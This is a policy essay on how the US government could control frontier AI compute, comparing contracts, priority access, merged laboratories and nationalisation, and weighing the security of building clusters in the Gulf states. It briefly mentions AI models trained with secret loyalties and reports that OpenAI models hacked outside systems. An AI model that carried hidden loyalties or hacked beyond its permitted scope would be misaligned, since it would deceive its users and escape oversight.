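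A government would pay nearly as much as a private company, since chips lose value at the same rate whoever owns them, but it could keep paying without going bankrupt. It might still refuse to delay the project. NASA had public money and no private investors to satisfy, yet schedule pressure contributed to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

The government could instead pay only for what private investors won't fund. If strong security added a tenth to the four companies' spending in 2026, it would cost $73 billion, well below the Manhattan Project's peak in today's money. A purchase contract could cover this and also pay the owner while a cluster is idle for safety work, much as some electricity markets pay power plants to be available when they aren't needed. Private investors would still pay for the chips and lose their money if demand fell short. The contract would have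 to specify who can order a halt, because a company might be reluctant to fall behind its competitors even if it were paid the same while its cluster was idle.

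## Putting the nation's compute under one authority

A contract can settle who may halt one company's cluster, but a national project would need authority over clusters owned by several companies. A government has at least six ways to get some or all of that authority. The table lists them from the loosest control to the tightest.

| Form | Chips | Staff | Commercial customers | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
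| Defence contracts | Companies keep them and sell the government computing time or models | Stay with their employers | Notice little | Ordinary procurement law |
| Consortium | Members keep them and contribute a share | Stay with their employers but work on joint teams | Notice little | An agreement among the members, with protection from antitrust suits |
| Priority access | Companies keep them but run government jobs first | Stay with their employers | Wait, or lose service | Defense Production Act, Title I |
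| Merger of laboratories | One company controls everything its members owned or rented | Have one employer, but can resign | Have one supplier instead of several | Merger law, probably with an exemption from Congress |
| Requisition | The government takes over the clusters for a time and pays for their use | Operators work under government orders, but can resign | Lose service unless the government continues it | Probably a new act of Congress |
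| Nationalisation | The government owns them | Work for the government or its contractors | Depend on government policy | An act of Congress, with compensation |

The US government already uses the first form. In June and July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each, first with OpenAI and then with Anthropic, Google and xAI. These contracts buy the use of models but don't pool any compute. A consortium can pool a little compute, but competitors who coordinate their work risk antitrust suits. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against such suits if they join a government-sponsored "voluntary agreement". The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in 2020 for makers and distributors of medical supplies.

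Priority access is probably the tightest form of control that existing law supports. Title I covers services and facilities as well as goods, so the government could try to order a cloud company to run its training job before anyone else's. Customers who lost their capacity could not sue the company for obeying. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests the government might even use these powers to take so much compute that nobody else could do a frontier training run, though she adds that its feasibility is contested. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reads the Act more narrowly, as a way to have government orders filled first.

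On either reading, the government gets the chips, but staff who dislike the project can leave because Title I excludes employment contracts. Many might, because much of the pay at AI companies comes as shares, which would lose value if the company could no longer sell its best models. The government would then have too few people who knew how to use its very large cluster.

Aschenbrenner expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less willingly. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and this one would be among the clearest cases. Even if federal officials decided not to sue, state attorneys general and private parties still could. A cautious government would ask Congress for an exemption before the merger.

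Presidents have seized whole industries before. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a 1916 law, and the owners got them back in 1920. Harry Truman had no such law when he seized the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. The Defense Production Act's requisition powers lapsed in 1953, so a president who wanted to seize clusters today would be in much the same position as Truman. Clusters would also be harder to give back than railways, because chips lose value so quickly. If the government kept them for five years, fair compensation would be close to the purchase price.

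Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely because of the cost, the lawsuits and the government's lack of recent experience in running large companies. The cost has risen since he wrote. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. At those prices, the two laboratories alone would cost about a tenth of a year's GDP.

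The government would get few chips for that money, because both laboratories rent much of their compute. It would mostly be taking over leases and many payment commitments. If it instead issued priority orders to the clusters' owners, it would pay only for the computing time.

### One project or several

The first argument for a single project is that it would reduce waste. The leading American laboratories train similar models on separate clusters, and because they keep their methods secret, they pay to repeat each other's experiments. One project would avoid much of this duplication and would also have more compute for its largest training run.

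A single project would also have one chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a project could set one threshold for pausing and stick to it. When she wrote, Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was getting ahead.

Fewer projects also mean fewer chances of an accident. Suppose that each of five laboratories has an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. A single project would be safer unless it ran more than four times the risk of a typical laboratory. (These numbers are made up, and the real risks are not independent. Laboratories use similar methods and hire one another's staff, so they may share the same mistakes, which makes the advantage of a single project smaller.)

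Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively argues against a single project. It accepts that one project would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could race each other and regulation might restrain separate companies. Competition also gives companies reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research. If a single project relied on a flawed alignment method, few people outside it would have both the skill and the motive to find the flaw.

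Advocates of centralising often argue that it would improve security, but Forethought is less sure of this than most of them are. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them. It would also be a more tempting target, and spies might begin spying on it earlier. Forethought suspects that a merger would do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has some of the best spies and would have the strongest motive.

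China might also respond by merging its own laboratories, in which case Forethought thinks the American lead could stay the same or shrink. On compute alone, this seems too pessimistic. Parrack's figures imply that if both countries pooled everything, the leading American project would have nine times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, up from about 3.5 times. The lead could still shrink if the merged project were slow and bureaucratic, or if China held it back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its laboratories to beat China would also find it politically harder to stop and make the system safe.

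Forethought's main objection is that one project would put too much power in too few hands. With no competitors, the project would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would fall behind it. Fewer outsiders would be able to detect a model with secret loyalties, meaning one trained to serve a particular person while appearing to serve everyone. The project would also be much closer to the White House than any of five companies could be, since there is only one president to work with. Congress could write checks and balances into the project's charter, but Forethought doubts they would last, because a government can change its mind about a charter, whereas a company with rivals has to compete to survive.

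Forethought says its view might be wrong if the government could secure one project but not several, if regulation failed to slow the race between companies, or if China lacked the chips to respond. It also thinks a good version of either arrangement would be much better than a bad version of the other. It suggests some designs between the two. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share slightly weaker models with companies that adapt and sell them. Or companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model.

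It also suggests making the leading project sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so the rule would keep rivals about a year behind. It would also give spies several more places to steal valuable weights from.

Aschenbrenner treats some form of centralisation as inevitable, but Forethought argues convincingly that it isn't. Higher training costs will reduce the number of projects, but two can survive if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. Governments will want to be involved for national security reasons, but they can do so through contracts and partnerships, as they do with fighter aircraft.

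### Safety rules for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't take a side on centralisation. She interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance about how a project under direct government control could avoid a catastrophe. She says there are four priorities but gives only three: keep assessing how hard alignment is, keep the option of giving up the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. She then lists seven safety features.

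1. **Information escalation.** Technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. Staff who disagree with a decision can take their case to a panel, through a representative if they want to stay anonymous.
2. **Pause protocols.** Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run by telling one designated person. A longer pause needs more senior approval.
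3. **Board oversight.** A civilian board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, approves training at each new scale and each new use of a model inside the project.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team looks for gaps in the safety measures. Another estimates the probability of catastrophe before each new stage.
5. **A geopolitics division.** Analysts track China's progress and prepare for crises such as stolen weights, threats of war or a coup from inside the project.
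6. **A verification project.** A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are keeping to an AI treaty, including controls built into chips.
7. **An automated research plan.** The board limits how much authority AI researchers have and how far they may speed up the work.

The emergency channel would be modeled on CRITIC, an existing channel that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast channel is useful only if leaders act on the message, and they don't always. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is a good argument for letting junior staff stop a run themselves.

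The geopolitics division would be separate from the people building AGI, so that nobody could exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious than it should have been.

The strictest part of the plan is a series of checkpoints before and after the main training, before internal use, and whenever a model gets new permissions. At each one, the technical team has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe, and the board has to approve it by a supermajority. American nuclear regulators require reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet give a figure like that for an advanced AI system. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project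 that followed her rules would therefore have to delay AGI until the science improved. A government that started the project to beat China might well prefer to change the rules rather than accept the delay.

The board may also be weaker than it looks. Hastings-Woodhouse models its appointments on those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a smaller nuclear safety board, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the Commission's five members. The board would also judge only technical safety and leave the strategic use of AGI to others. She mentions a coup as one scenario to prepare for, but otherwise treats concentrated power as outside her scope. The features she proposes therefore protect the country mainly against accidents, and much less against abuse by the people in charge, which is Forethought's greater concern.

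### Bringing in allies

Belfield would make the project harder for one government to misuse by including others. He proposes a US-led partnership with allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and with companies including Nvidia, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic. He ranks it against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities:

| Project | Ranks first for | Ranks second for | Ranks last for |
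|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Feasibility | Avoiding a race, keeping the peace, resisting misuse | Legitimacy, security, safety |
| One national government | Security | Legitimacy, safety, feasibility | Avoiding a race, keeping the peace, resisting misuse |
| The United States and its allies | Legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace, resisting misuse | Security | Feasibility |

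Belfield ranks the national project first only for security. He says that specialists disagree about these judgements, but argues that allies would share the cost of a joint project and that they control parts of the chip supply that the United States cannot replace. A rival would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because Washington would find it hard to persuade so many partners to join one in secret.

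The partnership would begin with a pilot in which the partners would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips, put them in a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model. Users in the member countries would use the model through a central service, or licensed companies would hold copies of the weights. If the pilot worked, larger clusters would follow, and the remaining private and national projects would join.

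At that stage, chipmakers might sell their best chips first, and eventually only, to the partnership for a set period. A company outside the partnership would keep its staff, customers and legal right to train models, but could not get the chips needed to train a frontier model. This would concentrate compute nearly as much as nationalisation, without the government buying any companies.

The United States would still make the decisions. Belfield expects allies to have a right to be consulted and the freedom to leave, and he thinks this would restrain the United States. It would do so early on, while the project still needed the allies' money and equipment, but once the chips and weights were in America, an ally that left would lose its access and take little with it. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project scientists and research, and that the United States then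 denied them the bomb. His preferred model, the F-35 fighter programme, is known for delays and overspending, and in 2019 the United States removed Turkey, one of the original partners, for buying Russian air defences.

Forethought later examined a broader version of the idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it describes as unfinished and doesn't plan to continue. One note in the series, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English.

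### What Washington has done

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade by giving researchers AI tools, data and computing power. It has drawn comparisons with the Manhattan Project, though its purpose is different. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reports 297 research projects at 369 institutions. One project is meant to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electricity grid in a day. The department also reports 20 participating agencies, while *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) puts the number at around 15.

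Agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing time and access to models. The four big technology companies spend that combined total in about four days. Individual awards are small by industry standards. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports a $159 million round in October. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. The mission's director, Darío Gil, told Wilkinson that a lack of money was limiting the mission's impact. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he has also denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

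Genesis pools some compute. It has brought one new supercomputer, Lux, into service at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and around 70 organisations have joined its consortium. But the companies keep their clusters and lend the government a little time on them. Even if the companies' entire $2.5 billion went on chips at the price of those in Colossus 2, it would buy about 78,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of that site's compute.

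The executive order of 2 June 2026 does not pool any compute. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the text describes this as voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing. Law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the order could still become a basis for more substantial federal oversight.

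Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. By October the administration had not published its rules. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) had already objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and avoided the usual rulemaking.

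This episode supports both halves of Forethought's argument. The government stopped a leading company from offering its best models without merging any laboratories or taking any chips, so it can have a chain of command without a single project. But the public could not read the rules it used, and a president with the same discretion over a single national project would have far more power. The order also applied to models that Anthropic had already built and doesn't limit how fast a company can train the next one, so Forethought's hope that regulation would slow the race is still untested.

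OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It adds only oversight, most of it by the companies themselves. They agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) likewise describes it as voluntary. Neither account mentions any commitment to share or limit compute. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

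In June Trump said that the government might take shares in AI companies, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the ones he named. Minority stakes would leave the companies' chips where they are. Adam Thierer argued against any such government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called for full nationalization on the grounds that oligarchs should not own a weapon of mass destruction.

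Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028. So far the government has taken more control over which models companies can release, but almost none over their clusters. Under existing law, it could go as far as getting priority access to those clusters. Merging the laboratories or seizing their clusters would probably require a vote in Congress, which has so far refused to give Genesis $1.2 billion.

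## The dispute over building clusters in the Gulf states

The US government can order a cloud company in Texas to run government jobs first, but it has much less power over a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Two Gulf states want to host some of the largest AI clusters in the world. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners and plans to expand it to 5 GW. Humain, a company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, plans more than 6 GW of capacity. In 2024 Aschenbrenner had already heard rumours of clusters in the region, and he asked whether Americans wanted a "capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship" to control the infrastructure for the next Manhattan Project.

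### Theft, seizure and pressure

Aschenbrenner feared that model weights would be easier to steal from a cluster in a foreign autocracy, and perhaps sent to China. A thief near the machines can use side-channel attacks, measuring a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions to work out what it is processing.

He also feared that the host would seize the data centre once the race for AGI intensified. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus will hold 2.02 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used for all its work in December 2025. A government that took it over would still need skilled staff and spare parts, and it would have to train its own model unless it also had the weights. A host could also take control without using soldiers, as Saudi Arabia did when it bought out the American owners of the oil company Aramco in stages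 between 1973 and 1980.

The host could also use the threat of seizure as leverage without carrying it out. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), lists milder forms of pressure, such as taxing a data centre's operator, making it work with local partners or requiring it to keep data in the country. Control of the electricity supply also gives the host leverage. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). In a summer shortage, Emirati officials would decide whether to cut power to the campus or to people's air conditioning.

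Aschenbrenner compared building clusters in the Gulf to American dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s. *If Compute is the New Oil*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, takes the comparison seriously but points out a difference. A producer can cut off oil at a single point, whereas compute needs chips, software, energy and buildings, and different countries control each of them. An embargo like that of 1973 would therefore be harder to impose, and the United States could retaliate by withholding chips. This makes a long campaign of pressure less likely, but withholding chips would do little against a host that expected to need its existing chips for only a year, the situation Aschenbrenner had in mind.

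Chips in the Gulf might also end up helping China. Smuggling them out of a guarded campus would be difficult, since a rack of Nvidia's recent servers weighs more than a tonne. A Chinese company could more easily rent them over the internet through a front company. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 gave up Chinese technology under American pressure, but CSIS thinks US officials are right to worry about diversion, given Beijing's technology ties with Abu Dhabi and Riyadh.

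CSIS is also concerned that chips sold for civilian use could make the hosts' own surveillance more effective. Police in Abu Dhabi and Dubai already use systems that analyse feeds from thousands of cameras, and both Gulf governments punish political dissent severely.

### Speed, money and the Chinese alternative

Supporters of Gulf sites say that building there would get more American AI running sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. They estimate that getting from approval to first operation would take about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. In the United States, a year's delay would cut the data centre's $10 billion value by $543 million, a bigger loss than if the price of electricity doubled. Before allowing for war, they found that the data centre would be worth the most in the UAE,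 3.5 percent more than in the United States. UAE officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve data centres first.

Two months is a small advantage, and it doesn't appear in the best-known projects. OpenAI had the first phase of its Abilene site running in 13 months, according to the same study. In Abu Dhabi, Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to June 2025 and expects the first 200 megawatts in December 2026, 18 months later. Eight months after clearing began at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the site was running more compute than that.

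The case for building in the Gulf is stronger if construction in America slows down, as it might with turbines scarce and local opposition growing. With an extra year's delay, the United States drops to fifth in the model, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. But Finland, India and Canada are democracies, and Aschenbrenner was willing to build in close democratic allies. American delays are therefore as good a reason to build in Canada as in the UAE.

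The Gulf's electricity supply is also limited. Its six monarchies generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. A 100 GW cluster of the kind Aschenbrenner projected for 2030 would use 876 terawatt-hours a year, more than all six countries generated in 2023. The 11 GW that the UAE and Humain plan would use about 96 terawatt-hours a year, which is possible but would require a lot of new generation.

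Capital is easier for the Gulf to supply. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander 2026), a working paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, puts the region's sovereign wealth at more than $5 trillion. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that backed Stargate, aims to build a $100 billion AI portfolio, which is what the four big American technology companies together spend in about seven weeks.

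Much of this Gulf money is going to the United States anyway. MGX and Kuwait's sovereign fund joined a group that bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator valued at $40 billion, and the Dubai developer Damac has promised at least $20 billion for data centres in America. Gulf investors can evidently profit from AI without clusters at home. Their governments might still make investment conditional on receiving chips, as the UAE has done.

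Another argument for Gulf clusters is that American companies would run most of them, choosing the staff, controlling who logs in and reporting to US regulators. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) calls a Gulf network tied to American firms a "force multiplier" that could spread American AI across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia faster than China spreads its own. American operation reduces the risk of diversion and ordinary theft, but it protects less against seizure by the host state, because a company's guards can't stop an army.

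Critics see a danger even in sales restricted to American operators. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, a 2025 article, argues that once one developer can use cheap Gulf energy and capital, the others will feel pressure to do the same, and the industry will move abroad without anyone having decided that it should.

Supporters reply that if the United States refuses, the Gulf will turn to China. CSIS considers China a viable alternative for both countries because it does not tightly control chip exports and leads in open models, which anyone can download and run. The article against offshoring says China cannot make enough advanced chips for itself, let alone for export.

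The figures support the critics for now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's AI chip production in 2025 at 1 to 4 percent of America's. Since the world added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year, most of them American designs, China made at most about half a million. The UAE's agreement with Washington allows for 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, or about 1.25 million H100-equivalents. China could not have matched that offer even if it had exported every chip it made. It may be able to later, and in the meantime a Gulf state can run Chinese models on American chips. Washington has a strong bargaining position today and some reason to use it before Chinese production grows.

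### From country limits to separate deals

Since October 2023 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to the Gulf. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, which sorted the world into three groups:

- Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them.
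- Every other country, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could buy about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027.

Companies that met strict security standards could exceed the national limit. An approved foreign company could buy up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents for one country. An approved American cloud company had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country in the middle group. The rule also introduced export controls on the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

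These limits would have allowed Gulf clusters large enough to serve customers but too small to compete with the biggest American sites. They never took effect. On 13 May 2025, while President Trump was in Riyadh, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

The administration replaced the limits with separate agreements. On 15 May, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest of its kind outside the United States. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. Fortune (2025) reported that G42 might buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the agreement, about four times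 what the Biden rule would have allowed it.

In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE had also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, more than two and a half times its annual GDP of roughly $540 billion.

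Chip exports still needed licences after the rule was withdrawn, and the licences came slowly. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that the first covered only chips that American companies would operate in the UAE, and none for G42. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. CSIS says that both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, G42's approved chips would use roughly a third of the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi.

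### What was running by late 2026

The UAE received its first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips under the new agreement in May 2026, a year after the announcement. In The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026), the Emirati ambassador in Washington said of his country's choice of American technology, "We are not hedging". Gulf News' *Al Otaiba* reports that he also said the first 200 megawatts would be running "very soon".

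| Project | Plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase | 1 GW for OpenAI, with G42 and Oracle | Epoch AI lists no capacity running. It expects 200 megawatts in December 2026 and 1 GW in January 2028 |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4 GW | Officials are revising the design |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | More than 6 GW | Humain says it is on schedule and is looking for investors |
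| Microsoft in the UAE | $15.2 billion of investment | More than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the country by November 2025 |

Epoch AI's date for the first 200 megawatts is uncertain because its latest satellite image of the site is a year old. That image showed two partly finished buildings and no clear sign of work on the others. A similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, is more than a year late.

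Humain is further from completing its plan. It wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Epoch AI puts the cost of the gigawatt in Abu Dhabi at $37.9 billion. At that rate, $2.5 billion would pay for 66 megawatts, about 1 percent of Humain's plan.

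Microsoft obtained its chips earlier, mostly with approval from the Biden administration. The company told Fortune (2025) that it used them to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. When the war reached the Gulf in 2026, the region therefore had ordinary cloud data centres and a modest number of AI chips, but no cluster of the size its governments had announced.

### The strikes of March 2026

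The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran confirmed that it had targeted AWS.

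AWS at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one site, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The next day it acknowledged the drone strikes and reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, further damage from firefighting. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quotes AWS's warning that recovery would be "prolonged".

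A cloud region normally has several availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power and networks, so a fire or power cut in one leaves the others working. The strikes took two of the UAE region's three zones offline at once, and customers lost storage, databases and computing across the region. Separate zones protect against accidents, which rarely happen in two places on the same day, but an enemy can attack several zones together.

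On 15 September AWS said it could not restore the data and services that customers kept only in one of its UAE zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, adds that the Bahrain region was effectively offline after several of its zones were damaged. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that customers had to move their work to other parts of the world.

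An AI company could protect its models from this kind of loss by keeping copies of the weights elsewhere, but it could not do the same for the chips. According to Epoch AI, the first two buildings of Stargate UAE will together cost about $7.6 billion to build and equip. A laboratory that lost them would have to wait for replacement chips along with other buyers.

Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE. In April its armed forces released a video with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map purportedly showing the site. Two people told Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked. Being close to the base may discourage the UAE from seizing the campus, but it makes an Iranian attack more likely.

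By September, according to Reuters' sources, officials were likely to replace the single ten-square-mile campus with a network of sites across the country. They were considering air defences, underground buildings and, to house the most sensitive data, data halls inside mountains. The first gigawatt of capacity would go ahead at the original site with some added protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

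### Whether the Gulf's advantages survive

Alexander finished most of his paper in late February, days before the strikes, and then added an assessment of the war. He still expects the Gulf to remain prominent in AI. He lists its advantages as committed leaders, surplus capital, cheap electricity, access to talent and a location between continents, and he does not think the war has removed them. Prolonged high oil prices might even leave some Gulf governments with more money to invest.

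In its commentary, published while the war was still "looming", CSIS warned that Iran and its allies could attack data centres as they had attacked oil facilities. In 2019 drones disrupted nearly half of Saudi Arabia's oil production, and in 2024 four undersea cables that carried about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East were cut in the Red Sea. CSIS still expected the United States to depend on Gulf energy and capital to expand AI quickly, and wanted Washington to treat the protection of Gulf compute as a national security priority.

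Alexander and CSIS agree that the Gulf will stay important. Alexander asks whether Gulf states can still succeed in AI, and they probably can. CSIS is concerned that their success would require the United States to defend its companies' data centres in a region it had hoped to pay less attention to. A national AGI project has even more reason to worry about this than an ordinary cloud company, because a project in a close race might not recover the months lost to an attack, whereas a bank could move its records to Frankfurt.

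Phillips-Robins and colleagues tried to put a price on the war:

| Scenario | Delay | Extra cost of buildings and other non-computing items | War insurance per year | Value compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5 percent higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10 percent | 0.5 percent of capital cost | 1.7 percent lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20 percent | 1 percent of capital cost | 7.8 percent lower |

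They call these figures highly uncertain, and the insurance assumption may be too low. They cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf had risen nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. If that price covered a year, insuring the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would cost about $1.9 billion annually, compared with $379 million at the rate in their long-war scenario. Insurers had also reduced the amount they would cover.

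Even the worst case in the table might not deter an investor. In the model, a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a data centre's value, so the gains from strong demand for AI would outweigh the losses from a long war. As with security, companies count only their own losses. An insurer would pay for a destroyed cluster, but nobody would compensate the country if it fell behind China as a result.

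### Training models or serving customers

The Gulf's location is useful for serving nearby customers. Data centres close to users respond slightly faster, which matters little to someone using a chatbot but could matter for robots, self-driving cars and live translation. Some countries also require certain data to stay within their borders. Neither consideration applies to training, because the chips in a training run communicate mainly with each other.

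Training models at a site abroad also exposes more to the host than serving customers from there. The site has to hold the developer's newest methods and unreleased weights, whereas a laboratory that uses Abu Dhabi only to serve customers can keep its methods and its best unreleased models at home. An attack on a training site could also interrupt research, while customer service can move to another data centre.

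Stargate UAE will be large enough for either use. If the chips in the first 200 megawatts ran for 100 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, they could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations, more than three times the compute that trained Grok 4. The full gigawatt could do eight times as much. The site will still be far from the world's largest, because OpenAI's planned New Mexico site should have two and a half times as much compute by the end of 2028.

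Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. It will have much more compute than that requires. In December 2025, OpenAI used half of its compute, perhaps 900,000 H100-equivalents, to answer users all over the world. Stargate UAE will have more than twice as much for a country of about 11 million people. The compute the country doesn't need will have to serve customers abroad or train models.

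The Emirati government wants to export AI. The South China Morning Post describes a plan to sell language models in markets that Western services such as ChatGPT have neglected, and CSIS reports that the UAE has committed $1 billion to AI infrastructure and services in Africa. But SemiAnalysis describes the 5 GW campus as a hub for training as well as inference.

The redesign may settle part of the question, because a campus spread across the emirates would be better suited to serving customers than to training models. But the first gigawatt of capacity will stay in one place.

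Serving customers still puts valuable weights at risk, because a model's weights must be loaded on the chips for it to answer questions. A laboratory could limit the damage by sending only older or weaker models to the Gulf, though customers there would complain and rivals might offer them something better. Technical protection of the weights would also help, but neither measure would prevent a host from taking the hardware.

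Aschenbrenner's rule that clusters belong in America or close democratic allies seems too strict for models that companies already sell to the public. It becomes more reasonable as models take over AI research, because a government that seized two million H100-equivalents and a working copy of such a model could use them to do its own AI research.

### How much American compute is in the Gulf

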